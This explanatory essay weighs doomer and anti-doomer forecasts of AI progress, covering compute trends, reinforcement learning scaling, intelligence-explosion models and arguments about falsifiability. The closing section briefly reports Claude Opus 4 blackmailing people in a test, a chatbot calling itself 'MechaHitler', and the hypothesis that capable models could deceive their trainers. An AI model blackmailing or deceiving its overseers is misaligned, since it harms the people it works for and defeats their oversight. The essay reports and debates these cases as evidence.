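# Doomer and anti-doomer forecasts of AI progress, and how far they can be checked

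## What doomers and anti-doomers disagree about

A *doomer* thinks advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. An *anti-doomer* rejects that view, perhaps because they expect slow progress, harmless machines or adequate safeguards. The two sides disagree mostly about danger, but they often also disagree about whether AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do when tested, will keep growing at their present rate. The next year or two will bring evidence about that rate.

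The dispute is mainly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write essays, solve mathematical problems and program computers. OpenAI makes the GPT series, and its rival Anthropic makes Claude. LLM developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for technology that can do whatever humans can do. Superintelligence usually means AI that easily outthinks people.

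### The labels and who objects to them

The word "doomer" predates the AI dispute. On internet forums in the 2000s it meant people who expected society to collapse once oil ran short, and by the late 2010s it had become slang for any hopeless pessimist. In AI, the word is most associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal calls him the godfather of the camp and explains its favourite shorthand, *p(doom)*, which means the probability a person assigns to AI destroying our species.

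Journalists now use "doomer" much more widely. In September 2026 the news agency AFP sorted the field into camps in *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026). It counted among the doomers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had already rejected the label. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). He resented the implication that he wants to slow things down. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance, and writes in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that many in this community would rather call themselves AI safety advocates.

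Doomers' opponents also go by several labels. Fortune (2024) describes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has called AI's safety critics "a cult", as an AI "boomer", while AFP describes him as an accelerationist. David Futrelle (2026) uses a harsher label in the title *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. "Anti-doomer" covers people who agree on little else. Accelerationists fear that regulation will stifle the industry. AI ethics researchers want regulation, but according to Lovely they tend to think that others have overstated the speed of progress, and they often dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which leaves room to take the first seriously while rejecting the second. A reader can infer very little about a person's predictions from the label "doomer"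 or "anti-doomer" alone.

### Speed and danger

Doomers and anti-doomers disagree about how fast AI capabilities will grow and how dangerous the result will be. People regularly treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said much the same about the notion of imminent AGI. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has written a book on controlling AI, told Lovely that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were thirty years away.

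Russell's reasoning is right, because a technology that could kill everyone in 2050 is still a threat. Whether AI will progress quickly and whether it is dangerous are related questions, since fast progress leaves less time to build safeguards and a weak system cannot do much harm. But answering one does not settle the other, and people defend all four combinations of answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander expect fast progress and great danger. With several colleagues they wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo has not softened his forecast. In autumn 2026 he wrote, "It seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," in a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety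 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Alexander is more cautious about the date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he says he thinks present trends lead to human-level performance towards the early end of his range, but calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect slow change and no catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, compares AI with electricity and so does not treat it as trivial. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as if it were a separate species. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting such systems to share human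 aims, and that controlling them does not look especially hard. They deny being AI sceptics and say their view could seem sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted both slow progress and mortal danger in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He expected that present methods would never reach AGI and that LLMs would end up as useful tools. Then, probably in the 2030s, somebody would find a different approach, and by default everyone would die within a year. Ruthenis wrote this in March 2025 and added that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. In November 2026, Mother Jones described frontier models as superhuman at mathematics. That is at least close to the exception he gave, so the post is safer to use as an example of the position than as a current forecast.

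Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI online (not the Narayanan whose argument appears above), holds the remaining combination of views: he expects rapid progress and does not fear it. In an autumn 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he said that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and that AI may already be smarter than any individual human. He puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre, which he thinks will prevent any single system from dominating. Shapira, who argues the doomer side, agrees with him about how quickly the technology is advancing but thinks a probability of zero is indefensible.

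A year of rapid AI progress would count against Ruthenis's forecast of speed and in favor of Prakash Narayanan's, but it would not be evidence for or against either's view on extinction.

### Three meanings of "slow"

Someone who says AI progress will slow down may mean that capabilities will stop improving, that they will improve more slowly, or that they will keep improving while the world takes a long time to change in response. Each of these claims has to be checked against different evidence.

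Few people predict outright that AI progress will stop. One commenter on *A Bear Case* comes close, arguing that LLMs had used up most of their capacity for general reasoning by GPT-3.5, in 2022, that they were now "asymptoting out" (approaching a limit), and that later gains were superficial. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker of having doubted further gains at every new GPT level since 2019. That is an opponent's summary, and the argument he quotes from Pinker addresses a different question, whether intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker denies that it is. He says any mechanism solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A reader could accept all of that and still expect capabilities to rise for years.

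Ruthenis expects progress to slow, with steep diminishing returns, but does not say it will plateau. He expects each new model to be subtly better than the last, and none to be fundamentally different. This forecast is harder to test than it sounds because he also doubts that the standard tests measure general intelligence, so higher scores alone would not change his mind.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the delay between an AI capability and its effects. In World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention (a new method or model) from innovation (a product that uses it) and diffusion, in which individuals and then whole organisations adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the pair report in *AI as Normal Technology* that almost a year after "thinking" models, which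 reason at length before they answer, came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users turned to one on any given day. That figure is from 2025, and use of thinking models jumped when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. This complicates their argument, because it shows that some delays last only until a company redesigns its product. Delays caused by medical liability rules or the need to reorganise a hospital will be harder to remove.

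A strong new model is immediate evidence against the claim that capabilities have stopped improving. It takes several models, released over many months, to tell whether progress has slowed. One model is hardly any evidence about whether AI will diffuse slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor insisted when GPT-5's poor reception won them new readers. They told those readers that neither disappointment with a product nor a breakthrough the next day was a good reason to change their minds about the thesis. Capabilities still matter somewhat to their argument. They think AI developers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

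### Measures and curves

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. In *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse reports that two older OpenAI models, o1 and its successor o3, scored 8% and 20% on it. Once scores get close to the maximum, the benchmark has reached *saturation* and can no longer show progress.

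METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularised the *50% time horizon*, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The time the model itself takes does not affect the measure. METR's original tasks came from software engineering, so a two-hour horizon on them does not imply a two-hour horizon in another field, such as nursing.

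The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. When two models both get nearly everything right on an easy test, that test cannot separate them, but the index gives a higher score to the one that does much better on a hard test. The scale has no natural zero, so a rise from 100 to 110 does not mean that a model has become 10% more capable.

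Growth is *exponential* when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Small differences in the doubling time, d, change the forecast horizon a lot. Hastings-Woodhouse gives METR's long-run doubling time as seven months and the figure for 2024–25 as four. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower pace and 64 hours at the faster one. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, growth is *superexponential*, as it would be in an intelligence explosion.

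A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the *inflection point*, when growth per unit of time peaks. The spread of a new appliance through a town of 100 households could follow such a curve, since at most 100 households can buy it. The comparison below shows this curve and an exponential that doubles every year, both starting at 1.

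| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

For two years the columns are nearly the same. The sigmoid reaches its inflection point between years six and seven, at 50 households, which is half its final height. Growth slows after that point but is far from over, although people sometimes talk as if it stops there.

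### The frontier at the end of 2026

Mother Jones reported that by November 2026 the best models were superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics, and had formidable cybersecurity skills. On the day that article was published, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The claim should carry little weight until other mathematicians have checked the proof. Companies may also have more capable models than the ones they have released. Singal writes that OpenAI announced in the autumn that it would hold back its latest model over safety concerns.

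Doomers and anti-doomers currently disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

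OpenAI published richer data later in the month and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar metric, even though many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The two findings concern different companies and could both be true. OpenAI's finding encouraged sceptics of a runaway explosion, who add that recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue. Ajeya Cotra of METR has said that some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. She also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

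## Why progress might continue and why it might slow

AI systems have improved mainly because developers have kept spending more on computing power and finding new ways to use it. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check has recently improved the systems a great deal, and AI may be starting to do some of the research. People who agree on most of the figures can still disagree about which resource will run out first, whether something else will replace it, and how much the world outside the laboratory will slow progress.

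### Computing power and money

Researchers call computing power *compute* and measure it in arithmetic operations. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and so far this has consistently produced better models. Epoch AI calculates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers have increased compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year.

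The supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI's figures, updated on 5 November 2026, show the computing capacity sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The biggest developers can outpace the supply only by taking a larger share of it, which they still have room to do. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold roughly 80% within five.

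After that, quadrupling every year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even a constant budget adds chips every year, the chips keep improving, and researchers can train new models on the compute they already have.

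The case for continued growth is that customers will pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates to models that need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. If AI companies kept tripling their revenue each year, they would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic has grown much faster than that, with its annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

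Money cannot remove every delay in expanding computing power. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and further growth requires more construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about six months, but building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and significantly upgrading a chip factory takes two. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about the end of rapid scaling, also noted that AI companies could take over spare capacity at the most advanced chip factories only as fast as suppliers could produce memory chips and packaging.

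Developers also cannot keep making training runs longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

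Sources disagree about whether finance is already the tightest constraint. In introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck and cited an estimate that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building programme that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Neither is ideal evidence, because companies that need to raise capital have reason to stress how scarce it is, and hardly any borrower's revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's.

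*Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, with about 1.4-fold coming from chips that deliver more compute per dollar. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase the post expects between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. The post puts the cost of a leading training system at $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and considers the second figure out of reach unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then. One commenter on the post argues that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take years to make full use of the compute they buy.

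Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow sooner because he thinks extra compute now improves models less than before. Developers used to put nearly all their compute into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Then they added *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL produced the thinking models, also called reasoning models, which use much more compute to answer each question. Compute used to answer questions is called *inference*.

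In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the gains from more inference and more reinforcement learning (RL), using OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. On competition mathematics problems, a hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. Companies could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of the training cost. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were probably close to that point, with perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning to come.

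He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising as developers spent more on inference, since a test that doesn't account for cost can fail to show the problem he describes.

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that costs fall too quickly for the burden to last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for the price of each token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, and Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that such costs usually fall five- to tenfold a year. It also called Ord's data on reinforcement learning thin, and cited an experiment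 in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute.

Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on a few curves from one company, so it is better to treat it as a rough guess. But falling prices are only a partial answer to his argument, because they lower the cost of matching last year's best performance, and he is worried about the cost of reaching next year's.

### New methods for old ones

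Optimists argue that when one method runs out, developers will find another, as they did when pre-training began to disappoint and they turned to RL and long reasoning. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, concedes that scaling would stall if companies kept doing exactly the same thing, but says they have twice come up with something new. It adds that better algorithms make compute go about three times as far each year, and that better hardware contributes another factor of 1.4. Together these give a 4.2-fold gain each year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment only keeps pace with the economy.

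Pre-training needs a successor or a new source of data. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained at the end of this decade could make good use of 1,400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including low-quality text. Developers can show a model the same text about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit, but this will not provide enough good text to fill the gap. Epoch AI thinks developers can get round the shortage by using images, video and text written by other models.

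Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think the problem is LLMs themselves. LeCun's argument, as a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* summarises it, is that humans take in enormous amounts of sensory experience before they learn to speak, whereas a language model starts with language. Its training method works well on text because the model chooses between only about 65,000 possible tokens, but a frame of video could continue in vastly more ways. LeCun thinks people and animals avoid this difficulty by predicting a compact summary of what comes next instead of every detail, and it is not clear how to make a machine do this efficiently. He still expects deep learning to provide the answer, while Marcus thinks developers will have to combine it with something else.

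Thane Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion in *A Bear Case* by looking at how models fail. A person who can do one task can usually do another very like it, but he found that LLMs often cannot. He inferred that they are competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in training and at problems very close to those. In his view, more training expands this set of problems but does not enable a model to stay on course through a long project in which every step depends on earlier ones and which, as a whole, is unlike anything in its training data. He therefore forecast only subtle gains, even for a GPT-6 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

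In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. One version of the rule gives a paradigm that is *a* years old a probability of a/(a + t) of surviving another *t* years, so the probability of replacement reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. LLMs date from 2017 and modern deep learning from 2010, so in 2026 there would be a 25% chance of an advance as large as LLMs within three years, and a 25% chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. He also does not expect a long wait after the new paradigm arrives, because companies already own the computers it would need.

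This shows that AGI is not necessarily far away even if LLMs are not enough. But it is weak evidence for any particular date, because the answer depends on the starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks includes a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. He replies that there are now far more AI researchers. He also expects that if scaling failed, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had until one worked, which is a guess about research that nobody has done yet. Still, Ruthenis, the sceptic, thought in 2025 that the missing ideas were five to fifteen years off, so the two are closer on this point than their tone suggests.

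### Answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the model's attempts. A program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of exercises without hiring anyone to grade them. This explains much of the speed of recent gains in mathematics and programming. It is also a reason to doubt that models will improve as quickly at tasks like running a school, where people may need years to find out whether a decision was good and may never agree.

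RL is an inefficient way to learn even when answers are easy to check. In pre-training a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that the shift from pre-training to RL cut the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The inefficiency grows with the length of the task.

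One crux is whether RL creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the original models could already solve the problems and that RL mostly taught them to do so in fewer attempts. If that held generally, pre-training would limit the abilities RL could produce.

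However, the runs in that experiment lasted only 150 to 450 training steps. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows that enough RL can create skill. Epoch AI says in its reply to Ord that RL has since let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference. The strongest reading of the experiment now looks doubtful, though it may still hold for tasks on which nobody has managed to train models at length.

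Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, doubts that high scores imply general improvement. In *State of play of AI progress* he explains that companies treat popular benchmarks as targets. They cannot honestly train on the test questions, so they pay for new data that looks practically identical. Scores rise steeply because researchers have decided to work on that kind of problem. He expects AI to become reliable at many things it could rarely do in 2025, and to enter new fields one by one. He thinks extending RL to physical machines and other real-world systems will be more like robotics, where progress has been slow and difficult. Ord similarly argues in the discussion thread that benchmarks have become less representative of other tasks since companies began to train so heavily on tasks they can check.

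In an April 2025 conversation with Arvind Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra described how the gains might spread anyway. A model that had practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples from real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Researchers call this *transfer*. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, but at the time he thought reasoning models were making AI's abilities more uneven. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because a fair test of transfer requires knowing what the model trained on, and companies do not publish that.

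### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement sounds as though it must lead to an explosion, but that depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. A simple equation for the growth rate of A, written g, is

g = k × R^λ / A^β.

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and a lower value means that additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) says how much harder it becomes to improve the software as it gets better. If a fixed number of humans do all the research, R is constant and growth slows down as A rises. If AI does all of it and R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes, in suitable units,

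g = k × A^(λ − β).

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The numbers below are only an illustration, using λ = 0.6 and a first doubling time of 12 months.

| Doubling | β = 0.3 (accelerates) | β = 0.6 (holds steady) | β = 0.9 (fades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
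| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |

With β at 0.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about five years and four months. That is impossible, so the equation has to fail before then. It can describe how an intelligence explosion would begin, but it can't be used to predict where one would end. Even when growth fades, A keeps doubling, though the fifth doubling takes longer than the first.

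METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but this increase fits all three columns, so we can't tell from it which one applies. According to a summary by Globaia, METR also found that AI models mainly help human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

Critics of the intelligence explosion forecast argue that research involves more than thinking. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI progress will speed up from twice the normal rate to 100 times within a few years, after accounting for the time experiments take. Lambert considers this very unlikely. He argues that companies short of compute will not give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of it for experiments, especially when they can spend it on known ways to improve the next model. Research also involves looking through data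 and following hunches. When he and his colleagues built a model called Tülu 3, they found that a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, of a kind that a system optimising a narrow score would not have looked for.

The equation shows how much a shortage of chips could matter. Suppose research effort, R, depends equally on AI labour, which is proportional to A, and on compute for experiments, C, so that R = √(A × C). If C stays fixed, doubling A raises R by only about 41%. This has the same effect as halving λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which, with β at 0.3, turns the explosion in the first column into steady growth. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, R stops rising and growth fades.

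People who expect an explosion reply that this underestimates what good researchers can do with a limited budget, since they could choose more informative experiments, run them faster and stop the failures early. They also argue that if experiments imposed a strict limit, other sciences should have reached a point where more research effort was useless, and none has. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies a narrower question that matters more, which is whether improvements discovered on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, automated researchers can make progress with small experiments. If the most important advances can be detected only at large scale, automated researchers will have to wait for time on large computers, as human researchers do.

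Lambert also suggests watching how companies divide their compute between research and serving customers. If a little more research compute produced very rapid progress, companies would have a strong reason to prioritize research. A falling share for research would suggest that they do not see such returns. This evidence is useful but ambiguous, since a company may serve customers to pay for the next round of research.

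### Contact with the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the outside world limits how quickly AI can improve, as well as how quickly people adopt it. For example, a travel-booking agent encounters unusual cases only when it books real travel. Its developer has to wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not accept ruined holidays while the agent learns. Narayanan expects models to learn to handle such cases without hand-written rules for each one, but he thinks much of that learning will have to happen inside real organisations.

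The consequences of mistakes matter too. A reader can notice and ignore an error in an AI-written research report, but when a shopping agent makes an error, it has already spent somebody's money. Narayanan uses this to explain why research tools became useful earlier than shopping agents. He calls the difference between doing something once and doing it dependably the capability–reliability gap, and in April 2025 he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would close it. Cotra suspected that one or two missing skills might account for most of the gap, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If so, AI could become reliable quickly and in many fields at once.

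Her main reply is that AI companies do not have to wait for the rest of the world. They can use their systems to write their own code and run their own experiments, where they control the data and bear the consequences of failure. She worries that companies will concentrate on speeding up AI research and put only enough effort into products to keep the money coming in. Outsiders would then see little change for a while, and then a great deal. Narayanan thinks this unlikely because so much learning happens through deployment, and he notes that companies have already had to work on products more than they wanted to.

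Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Cotra asks where explosive consequences will first appear, while Narayanan describes how long it takes to change the whole world. A hospital waiting until 2045 to adopt AI would not stop a company from automating its research in 2028. But the company will get stuck if its research depends on lessons from hospitals, law firms and factories. The speed-limit argument is convincing for work that relies on unwritten knowledge and where errors have serious consequences. It is much weaker for programming and machine-learning experiments, which AI companies can test in-house and which a feedback loop would need first.

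Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI systems inside the companies were leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money.

### When each mechanism should show

The forecasts are for different dates. Some of the dates below were predicted explicitly, and others are calculated from a stated number of years.

| Driver | If progress continues | If it slows |
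|---|---|---|
| Compute and money | Present trends last until 2030 (Epoch AI) | Appreciable slowing from 2027 (Ord); funding stops growing by about 2029, with the effect obvious by 2031–32 (*Slowdown After 2028* and a commenter) |
| Methods | A 25% chance of a new paradigm by about 2029–31 (*New Paradigms Won't Save You*) | LLMs never reach AGI, and the missing ideas arrive in about 2030–40 (*A Bear Case*) |
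| Checkable answers | RL creates general new abilities, which should be clear by 2028 | RL mostly draws out what pre-training put there, which should also be clear by 2028 (*Slowdown After 2028*) |
| AI research | An intelligence explosion begins in 2027 (Kokotajlo) | No autonomous take-off for at least a few years after 2025 (Lambert) |
| Contact with the world | AI companies change internally within a few years, before most outsiders notice (Cotra) | Effects on the wider economy build up over decades (Narayanan) |

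Only Ord and Kokotajlo make opposing forecasts that a reader can begin to check in 2027. Rapid progress that year would count against Ord's forecast but barely against the funding argument, which allows rapid progress until the end of the decade. Slow progress would count against Kokotajlo's forecast unless companies had deliberately paused, since a pause could explain the delay without any of these mechanisms. Narayanan's forecast covers decades, so no test in the next two years could settle it.

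## Turning a claim about AI progress into one that can fail

Ord and Kokotajlo gave dates, so readers can start checking their forecasts in 2027. Many other claims about the future of AI include no date, no measure and no result that would count against them. Anti-doomers often complain that predictions of extinction are *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. The complaint is partly right, but it also applies to a good deal of writing by sceptics.

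### The charge against the doomers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book contains no theory anyone could test. They are not neutral, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

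Their standard is fair, though. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about earlier, weaker systems, which can be checked without building a deadly superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviours, so these cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this is like suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

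This objection has some force. If blackmail makes the theory more probable, a year without blackmail must make it at least slightly less probable.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to p(doom) on similar grounds, because a 30% probability of doom is consistent with both humanity's survival and its extinction. We can check a weather forecaster who says 30% by looking at hundreds of other days with the same forecast, but we have no such record for human extinction. The essay does praise some AI forecasts, though, such as researchers' early bets that larger models would keep improving, because those bets could have failed.

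### Which replies work

Defenders of the doom argument reply that a claim can only be tested against a rival that predicts something different. Someone who said twenty years ago that machines would soon hold conversations and write programs made a risky prediction, because many people thought it impossible. But that prediction can't decide between a doomer and an anti-doomer who also expected powerful AI but thinks it will be harmless. If the two expect the same things to happen next year, neither can single out the other's view as untestable.

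This is correct, but it doesn't make every theory equally good. A theory that allows almost any outcome is unlikely to be proved wrong, so it should get little credit when one of those outcomes happens. A person who gives a result a 90% chance stands to lose more credit if it doesn't happen than a person who gives it 50%.

Another reply, which is entirely right, is that a claim can be hard to check without being false. "AI will not kill everyone" is no easier to test today than "AI will kill everyone", so if untestability counted against one, it would count equally against the other. It cannot be evidence against both a claim and its negation. But great confidence in a claim that nobody has been able to check does deserve suspicion.

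People have argued over how much a confident forecaster should be able to say about the years before the predicted outcome. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, one reader argues that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 don't have to predict tomorrow's weather, but should have something to say about 2040 and 2070. Another reader answers that people as early as Leonardo da Vinci guessed humans would fly, because birds could, long before anyone had a working flying machine.

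The flying example shows that someone can correctly predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But Leonardo's reasoning supported only the conclusion that flight was possible. It would not have justified 95% confidence that the first aircraft would crash and kill everyone on board, which is closer to what the most pessimistic doomers claim about AI.

Some doomers also object to the demand for experiments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. A model too weak to deceive its trainers will not do so in any number of tests. The commenter is right that an argument can be a reason to worry before there is any experiment. But an argument with several uncertain steps seldom supports near certainty, and nobody can yet test the later steps of this one.

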